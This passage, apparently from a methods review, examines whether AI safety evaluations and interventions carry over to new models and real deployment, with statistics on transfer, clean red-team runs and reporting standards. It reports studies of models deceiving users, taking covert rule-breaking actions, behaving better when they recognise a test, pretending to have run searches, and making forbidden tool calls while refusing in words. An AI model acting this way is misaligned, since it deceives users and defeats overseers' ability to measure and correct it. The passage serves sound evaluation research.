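A method can succeed on small models and still fail at a company's production scale. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents scored 0.97 on small Qwen models and two human researchers scored 0.23, where 1 means recovering all of the strong model's potential. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the most effective method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training. That does not prove the effect was zero, but success on the small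 models was a poor predictor of the production result.

Methods can also fail to transfer between models of similar size. Harmless further training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Researchers have proposed more than thirty remedies, typically testing each on their own weakened model with their own judge. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, compared remedies under one protocol using the SafeTune software library. They tested two Llama models, a Gemma and a Qwen, which refused 66% to 80% of harmful requests before the further training, averaged over seven tests. Seven methods meant to protect a model during training did not transfer across model families. Refusal rates with these methods were at most 22%, barely better than with no protection.

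Three methods that repair a model's weights after training were more consistent, with refusal rates within 0.003 of one another on eight combinations of model and training subject. The three repairs perform alike, but each could still help some families more than others. Seth and colleagues identified them as the top three from a longer list using the same results, so their scores may be inflated as described above. Each number comes from a single run.

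Training on code can affect even related models very differently. In the same study, it lowered the refusal rate by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B, 29.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 in Qwen3-4B. A repair that suits one of these models may be too weak or unnecessary for another.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tests attacks on seven models but defences on only two of them, with 20 prompts each. With one defence, which has the model paraphrase a request before answering it, successful attacks fell from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 10 to 12 on Mistral-7B. The rise could easily be chance. The 50-point difference between Llama's 40-point fall and Mistral's 10-point rise is less likely to be, since its margin of error is about 39 points either way if the runs are independent.

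However, the scorer failed to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes and counted them as successful attacks. In the full set of 250 prompts, at least 49 of the 102 successes it recorded against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals. Some of the nine successes in the smaller test may also have been refusals, in which case paraphrasing helped less than it seemed to. Niloy and Rahaman call the defence results provisional. These results are a reason for a developer to test paraphrasing on the model in question, but they do not establish that it makes Mistral-7B less safe.

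### Adapting an intervention to a new model

Steering is hard to transfer because a direction in one model's internal activity has no meaning in another's. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a direction linked to unsafe tool calls in each of three small models, then converted it for a larger model from the same family. They gave both models the same harmless inputs and learned a linear map *W* from the small model's activity to the larger one's. The converted direction is

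$$d_R=\frac{W d_S}{\lVert W d_S\rVert}$$

where *d*<sub>S</sub> is the direction in the small model and *d*<sub>R</sub> the direction in the larger one.

Steering against the converted direction lowered the rate of unsafe calls from 48% to 13% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 19% to 11% in Ministral-3-14B. The researchers could not select a steering strength for Qwen3.5-27B because the model made no relevant calls in the 340 trial responses.

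PRISM used separate scenarios to find the direction, choose the layer, set the strength and test the result. But the researchers had already seen earlier results on the test scenarios, and they say the final run is not an independent replication. The reductions for Llama-3.1-70B also range from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. When the researchers steered the same model towards unsafe calls instead, a direction built from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the real one. This makes it less certain that the map carries over something specific to unsafe behaviour.

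Bonás and colleagues also set the steering strength using the larger model's own responses, so their result shows that a developer with access to the new model can adapt the method to it, but not that it works unchanged. By contrast, *SEDATE* (2026) kept its steering directions and threshold fixed on four new datasets and several new languages. It still did better than the alternatives on the new datasets and lost only a little of its effect in the new languages.

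Anyone who reports a transfer test should say what stayed the same. Chen and colleagues transferred a recipe and repeated its short training run on the larger model, so their result doesn't show whether a fixed set of weights or a fixed steering direction would transfer. Settings can matter as much as the method. In a medical example from SafeTune, applying one repair at a fifth of its full strength raised a model's refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72%, but applying it at full strength lowered the rate to 13.5%.

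### A ladder of tests

Developers can start with new items, which are cheap, and move on to tests that differ more from the development set-up:

| Test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Unseen questions from the same benchmark | The gain was not just luck in selection |
| New benchmark | Another team's test of the same behaviour | The method does more than fit one benchmark's style |
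| New kind of test | Conversations with an auditor instead of single questions | The behaviour changes in other situations too |
| Larger sibling | From 8 to 70 billion parameters in one family | The method survives an increase in size when much else is similar |
| New family | A model from another developer, with different starting weights | The method does not depend on one family's data or weights |
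| Later generation | A model released after the method was final | The method may work on the next release as well |

Some tests fall between these rungs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety training in 44 languages and an evaluation in 60. In the 16 languages left out of training, the success rate of attacks fell to nearly the same level as in the others. This is good evidence that the training works across languages, but not that it works against new kinds of attack.

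The first three rungs change the test and the last three change the model, so passing a high rung does not imply passing the lower ones. A method may work on a new model family when tested on the development benchmark, but fail every other test on that family. It is also common to run many tests on few models, as in the 2025 training against scheming. A developer who wants to claim that a method generalises to both new tests and new models should run the held-out benchmark on the new models.

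Success in one new family does not show that most families will respond well. If an intervention helps in all of *k* randomly chosen, unrelated families, the 95% upper limit on the share of families it fails to help is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>. That is 95% after one family, 63% after three and 26% after ten. The size of the gain also matters. A method that gains 20 points in development and 2 on a held-out test has passed, but a developer should plan for a gain closer to 2.

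If a method fails a held-out test and the developer revises it in response, that test becomes a development test. The revised method needs another held-out test, so it helps to keep several in reserve and start with those that take the fewest resources to run.

The last step is to test the method on models released after it was finished, which means waiting for them. Independent comparisons such as SafeTune can provide some of this evidence sooner. LISA, one of the seven protective methods that failed to transfer, dates from 2024, before the Gemma and Qwen models in that comparison came out. But those models differ in both family and generation from the ones LISA's developers used, so either difference could explain the failure. Testing LISA on a later release from one of the original families would separate the two explanations. The test should preferably use newly written items, since the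 later model may have been trained on the old ones.

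## Check whether test results carry over to real use

An intervention that works on later models and unfamiliar benchmarks may still fail in a product. There, the model may have tools that let it act as well as write, it may see no sign that anyone is testing it, and it may answer millions of requests instead of a few hundred. Any of these differences can make a good test score misleading.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

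Most refusal tests score only what a model writes. An agent also makes tool calls, commands that the surrounding software carries out, such as a database query. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also avoid making forbidden tool calls. Six models worked in simulated jobs in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, with four or five mock tools in each. In most runs, a user asked for data that the model had no permission to fetch, often with a jailbreak. A fixed rule, rather than a judge model, decided whether each call was forbidden.

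Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The cautious prompt added that the model should check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the third prompt urged it to call tools proactively. The study has 17,420 usable runs, about 13,500 of them with forbidden requests. The table gives the percentage of these in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

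| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Tool-encouraging | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |

The cautious wording helped all six models, by 28 points on average. If the six were a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh model would run from about −3 to +59 points, so a gain is likely but its size is very uncertain. A developer who saw only GPT-5.2's 73% result and then wrote a product prompt that encouraged tool use could get 16%.

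In percentage points, Claude's score changed least between prompts and GPT-5.2's changed most. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that Claude's safety comes largely from its training and GPT-5.2's largely from the prompt. But part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because a score of 80% has little room to rise. Compared with the worst prompt, the best prompt multiplied the odds of a safe run by about 14 for GPT-5.2, 7 for Claude, and 4 for Grok and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 is therefore the most sensitive to the prompt on both scales, but Grok and DeepSeek are steadier than Claude when the change is measured in odds.

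Under the cautious prompt, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs, about 5% of those with forbidden requests. All six models did this. A test based only on the text would have counted all of these runs as safe. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). For Claude, the figure was 7.2%.

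The model's words and actions don't necessarily conflict in such a run. The scorer read only the last message, which came after all the tool calls, so the model may have fetched the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. In a hospital, the query alone could break the rules, but reading a patient's details out to a stranger would be worse. GPT-5.2 did the equivalent in 19% of runs under the cautious prompt and 54% under the tool-encouraging one, making a forbidden call and then including personal data in its answer.

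Claude's lead under the neutral prompt is also hard to interpret. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of those runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, every model was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and does not judge requests better. They may be right, but good judgement would produce much the same figures. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a model that recognised an improper request would make no calls, and that run would be left out of the 11% to 24% figures. Checking how often each model uses its tools on permitted requests would help separate the two explanations.

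DeepSeek became safer when the prompt urged it to use tools, because it then made fewer tool calls (1.8 per run instead of 3.4). The study does not explain the drop.

Software that blocked forbidden calls did not noticeably reduce how often models attempted them, though the study could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. The software did reduce leaks of personal data, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. The mock tools had no logins or permissions, so the rates in the table describe what models attempt, and the same attempts would do less harm in a well-guarded product.

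*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains why a model's answers about a situation may not predict what it does as an agent. A questionnaire might state that the model is about to be replaced and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would instead see lunch plans, a fire-safety document and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to infer what the email meant. It could also choose from thousands of actions instead of two, and each action would change what it saw next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give reasons to doubt that questionnaire results carry over to agents, but they do not measure whether they do, and they accept that the question is still open. An evaluator making claims about agents can avoid depending on this open question by giving the models tools in the test and scoring their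 tool calls.

### Training against scheming

The anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, passed many of the checks in the previous section, but its main result is still in doubt. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The training covered only a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking a rule.

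The tests were much broader. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), there were 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately and by different methods. They included opportunities for sabotage, cheating and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the results, along with how often the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested:

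| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before | Mentions of a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

After training, covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but the models also recognised tests more often, which alone can lower the measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises one test in ten, its measured rate is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2%. If training raises recognition to six in ten and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 9.2%, although users would still see 20%.

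The researchers edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, then let the model continue from there. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and less common when they inserted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test". The edits changed the remarks while keeping the situation the same. Simply comparing runs with and without such remarks could not have shown this effect, because a model may mention testing more in situations where it would have behaved well anyway.

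The experiment shows that awareness can reduce covert actions, but not how much of the 30-fold fall it caused. If we assume that both sets of published rates cover the same runs, we can use them to set a rough limit. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of runs. If it had acted covertly in all of those runs, its covert action rate would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13.0% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. So the runs in which the models mentioned testing can't explain the whole fall in either model. Awareness that the models never put into words might explain more of it.

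OpenAI also tested deception on conversations representative of ChatGPT's real use, where a typical failure is claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. The training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, which still leaves one conversation in seven deceptive. The fall was larger in percentage points than in the scheming tests, but smaller in relative terms. OpenAI names awareness as one possible reason for the smaller relative improvement, but warns that the two methods of measurement differ too much for a direct comparison. The halving is still the better starting point for forecasting an effect on ordinary chats, because the conversations tested are much closer to them.

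Later training can also weaken the effect. When the researchers trained o4-mini further on capabilities such as coding, its covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. In a separate run that trained only capabilities, mentions of testing rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples. Evaluators can therefore expect such mentions to become more common even in models that receive no safety training of this kind.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

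Newer models recognise tests fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

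All the judging models rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those with other models, so comparing tests of one model with real chats from another may measure writing style rather than the ability to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* also shows only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act differently as a result.

Mentions of testing in a model's reasoning are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. Each model's internal activity could be used to distinguish test prompts from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal and the mentions were almost unrelated across prompts, with correlations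 below 0.19. The test prompts also differed from the chats in subject and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences.

Researchers disagree about whether models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention testing more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues which found that such mentions have little effect on behaviour.

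One reason for the disagreement may be that "this is a test" can mean different things. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B's reasoning about potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a request tested its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the request tested its boundaries. They then inserted one kind of thought or the other into reasoning that had not mentioned testing, and 10 of 11 such insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. The average effect across both kinds of awareness could easily be near zero. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise reports that awareness can lead a model to try to pass the test or to help with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake.

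A model that complies with a harmful request because it thinks the scenario is fictional may be safer in real use than in the test, so awareness of being tested does not always make results too optimistic.

A model can keep behaving differently in tests even when mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The difference between test and real use was still 7.0 percentage points in their main model and 65.3 in a smaller one. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the result doesn't show how often this happens in models without such training.

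Changing a model's internal activity may affect its awareness of being tested even when its reasoning doesn't reveal that awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that damping Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. Steering experiments like this one need a placebo for comparison.

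An evaluator should measure a model's awareness of being tested both with and without the intervention. If awareness rises along with the safety score, the intervention may have made the model safer, or the model may be behaving better because it recognises the test. Editing the model's reasoning, as with o3, is the most direct way to separate these explanations. Sometimes no reliable conclusion is possible. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

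### Tests built from real conversations

A more direct solution is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader counts how many of the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same grader counts misbehaviour in its real conversations to check whether the forecast was right.

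Simulated conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many of the conventional tests recognisable. On three measures of awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

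The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For three of these releases, they compared forecast and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and most forecasts were within two to five times the actual rate. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but forecasts that got only the rough order of magnitude right would also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

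A harder standard for the simulation is to be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and Williams and colleagues found no support for their preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall. It did better on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption on 8 of 11.

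For someone judging an intervention, the direction of a change often matters most. Across the releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only disallowed content such as sexual material. On the changes that both methods could predict, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, hardly better than guessing. These results are a good reason not to treat difficult prompts as a forecast of everyday behaviour, though they can still show what a model does under pressure.

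The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

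Copying that software is hardest for agents, whose tools depend on files and services that keep changing. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses during coding work. When the imitating model had only basic information, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to services raised this to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

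Outside evaluators seldom have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and predictions from WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. WildChat is therefore useful as a rough check, but not as the only basis for a decision. It might also work less well for other companies' models, since both the conversations and the tested models came from OpenAI.

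The forecasts cover only part of real use. They exclude business customers, conversations with attachments, and software that others build on OpenAI's models. They also predict what the grader will flag, so if the grader misses a kind of harm before release, the count after release will probably omit it too.

OpenAI compared successive models, but a developer could test a safeguard the same way by generating replies to the same conversations with and without it. The rarer the failure, the more conversations the test would need. If a safeguard halved the rate of calculator hacking from 35 cases per 100,000 replies, a test with 100,000 replies in each group would find about 35 cases without the safeguard and 18 with it, which is only moderately strong evidence that it worked.

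### What a clean run shows about rare failures

Evaluators often report that a model produced no harmful responses at all. How much this means depends on how rare the harm would be in an unsafe model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities, that a model fails at an elevated rate *p*<sub>u</sub> or at an acceptable rate *p*<sub>s</sub>, here half as high. After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by

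$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, then 138 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.995)<sup>138</sup>, or about 0.5. This doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance of the higher rate at one in three.

Even 520 clean prompts, the size of AdvBench, do little to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who gave the higher rate a 50% chance would lower that to about 44%. A clean run is likely at either rate, since a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts gets through 520 without a failure 59% of the time.

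Kaur calculates how many clean prompts different conclusions require:

| Conclusion | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds of the elevated rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A model with the elevated rate would have a clean run less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

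The results in the first two rows depend on comparing a failure rate with one half as high. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 69 clean prompts would be enough to halve the odds of a 1% rate.

A single failure does not always count against a model. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five failures at a failure rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so finding just one is evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure is evidence for the higher rate and multiplies its odds by 1.54.

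### From 520 prompts to a million requests

A clean run also gives an upper limit on the failure rate, without any need to choose two rates to compare. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean run would occur only 5% of the time. For 520 prompts,

$$(1-p)^{520}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/520}\approx 0.0057$$

or about 0.6%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

At a failure rate of 0.57%, a product that received a million requests like the test prompts would fail about 5,700 times. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out thousands of failures. If only one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, the limit for those requests would be about six failures per million requests overall, and the test would give no limit for the other 999,000. Lowering the limit to one failure per million relevant requests would take about three million test prompts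 with no failures.

Even the limit of 0.57% assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of one idea. Suppose the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a group. The design effect, the same correction that applies to related models, would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The prompts would then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, raising the limit to roughly 1.1%. A statistical model of the groups can give a better estimate, which Kaur advises reporting alongside the simple limit.

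Sampling several responses to each prompt creates the same problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described four problem cases among 328 prompts, and the model had answered each prompt five times. Kaur points out that this gives the share of prompts with a problem, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

### Why ten clean runs do not add up

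Suppose ten models each answer the same 520 prompts without a failure. The limit on each model's failure rate is still 0.57%. Pooling the 5,200 answers lowers the limit to 0.058%, but only for the average failure rate of the ten models. The average would be within that limit even if nine models never failed and one failed 0.57% of the time. In a million relevant requests, that one model would fail about 5,700 times.

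The formula shows why the other nine don't help. If model *m* has failure rate *p*<sub>m</sub>, the chance that all ten have clean runs is

$$(1-p_1)^{520}\,(1-p_2)^{520}\cdots(1-p_{10})^{520}$$

Only the first factor contains *p*₁, the first model's failure rate, so the other models' results provide no direct evidence about that rate.

If earlier studies had shown that similar models almost always have similar failure rates, clean runs from nine models would be indirect evidence that the tenth has a low rate too. A hierarchical model could use this evidence, but results from ten models with no failures provide almost no information about how much failure rates vary between models.

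The models also answered the same 520 prompts. If none of these includes a long conversation or a document with a hidden instruction, testing ten more models will not reveal a rare failure that occurs only in those conditions. Doubling the number of different prompts given to one model would support a claim about that model better than testing ten more models would.

### Looking for rare failures on purpose

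Attackers adapt to fixed tests by looking for what the tests leave out. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

A skilled search can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of testers would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With an elevated failure rate of 0.1%, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. The whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because the testers choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

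Even if the team has a high success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator also needs to know how often it finds failures in acceptable ones. If that rate were 85%, a search that found nothing would lower the odds that the new model is unsafe by only a third. One way to estimate both rates is to have testers search a model with a known flaw and another that experts consider acceptable. Evaluation awareness can also distort these estimates. If the new model recognises the search as a test but the flawed model doesn't, the evaluator will overestimate the testers' ability to find flaws in the new model and be too reassured if they find none.

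## Report the results so that others can judge their reach

In autumn 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their first scores differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three teams had put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams had even used the same examples.

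The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the rule for extracting the final answer from its response. A tight limit can lower the score by cutting the model off before it answers, and a crude rule can lower it by missing correct answers in an unexpected format. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American team's 96.4% and the British team's 94.8%.

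If the teams had been testing three different models, they would probably have reported the gap as a difference between the models. The same fault can also be mistaken for the effect of an intervention. For example, if a cautious prompt makes responses longer, a tight length limit will cut off more of them in that condition. Nobody could have identified the cause from the scores alone, and readers of a published evaluation seldom have the code and logs that the three teams had.

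The teams deliberately used different prompts on a second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3 out of 100. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent time improving the prompt, and got 82.7. Both scores are correct, but either would mislead readers if reported without its prompt.

### What to include

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
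|---|---|
| Exact model versions, providers and dates of the runs | Crediting an intervention with a change that the vendor made |
| The rule for choosing models and tests, with any that the evaluator tried and dropped | Taking a selection of successes for a typical result |
| Full prompts, token limit, other settings, tools and scaffold | Mistaking a difference in set-up for a difference between models |
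| The scorer, its rubric and its error rates against human labels in each condition | Mistaking the scorer's errors for an effect |
| The score in every cell | Overlooking a model that got worse |
| The score for every item in every run | Using the wrong margin of error for a comparison |
| Exclusions and failed runs in each condition, with reasons | Mistaking missing answers for an effect |
| Uncertainty, and whether it concerns new items, models or families | Applying a margin for the tested models to other models |
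| Planned analyses, separate from later ones | Taking a lucky finding for a successful prediction |
| Funding and ties to the developers | Treating an interested party's result as independent |

The provider matters because companies that host the same open model may run it differently, for example with less precise weights to save memory. NAAIMES recommends comparing a small first run with published scores and investigating any large difference. It also advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the model's, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run so that no one later mistakes a trial run for a result.

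Exclusions can change an effect considerably. Suppose a model refuses 280 of 400 harmful requests (70%) without a cautious prompt. With the prompt, it refuses 288 and complies with 72, and the other 40 return an error. Leaving out the errors gives a refusal rate of 80% and an effect of +10 points. If the errors came from the provider's safety filter and count as refusals, the effect is +12 points. If they count as failures to refuse, it is +2 points. Readers can't work out all three effects from the percentages alone, but they can if the evaluator also publishes the number of errors in each condition.

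A margin of error is hard to use without a definition. The American and British teams gave their GSM8K scores as 96.4 ± 0.5 and 94.8 ± 0.6 but did not say what the ± meant. For the benchmark's 1,319 test problems, these margins match one standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. Even those would cover only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. They would not cover faulty software, which made Singapore's first score 6.3 points too low, an error more than ten times either margin.

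### Why the item-level results matter

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

That conclusion is right for those scores, but overlapping intervals are a poor general guide when both models have answered the same questions. Suppose the second model gets 91 right. Its interval, 84% to 95%, still overlaps with the first model's. If it got the same 83 questions right plus eight more, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence of a difference. If it instead missed 9 of those 83 and got 17 others right, the p-value is 0.17. The totals are the same in both cases,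 so readers need the item-level results to know which p-value applies.

Results for separate runs are also useful. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes two kinds of agent that can have the same success rate: one that always fails the same tasks, and one that fails different tasks on each run. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second. The comment therefore recommends reporting how much each task's result varies between runs, and its researchers ran every task five times.

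Evaluators have good reasons to keep some test material private. Requests about weapons or working jailbreaks could help an attacker, and developers may train later models on any questions that evaluators publish. ISED proposes three levels of disclosure, one each for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. It warns that releasing even part of a test lets developers generate similar training questions, so evaluators have to hold back a large share of it.

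An evaluator who withholds the text of the test items can still publish a file that lists the model, item number, condition, run and score. Others could then recalculate every interval and comparison. They could not check whether the items were sensible or the scorer was right, so an independent body would need to see the text and say publicly what it had checked.

### What evaluators publish now

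Few evaluations come close to this. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed the papers that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Later users of these benchmarks may report more or less.

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined published results and built a public tool that combines a description of each benchmark, the record of each run and information about each model. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its cards also trace each score to its source. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, and the score comes from a collection by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

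The tool flags results that lack basic settings such as temperature and token limit. The token limit was one of the two settings that had differed between the three institutes. At least one basic field was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these fields and the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them. The original reports may be more complete than these figures suggest, because a field can be empty in the tool's sources even if the developer published the setting elsewhere.

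Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so nobody can yet say whether a second team would get similar results for them. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate may not apply to other benchmarks, because those that attract several evaluators are unlikely to be typical.

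Developers' safety reports have similar gaps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of test items and the conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

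Of the 23 criteria assessed, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. All three reports omitted sample questions, full details of how the testers got the model's best performance, and specific conditions that would have falsified the conclusions. Without such conditions, a company can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

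One of their examples shows how the choice of test version can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task, though OpenAI was hardly negligent, since SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder version when the report was published.

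In fairness, the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose the reports because they were among the most detailed available. The researchers sent their assessments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before settling the scores. But all three had helped to write STREAM, so their comparison did not independently test whether its criteria are the right ones.

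### Where the standards stop

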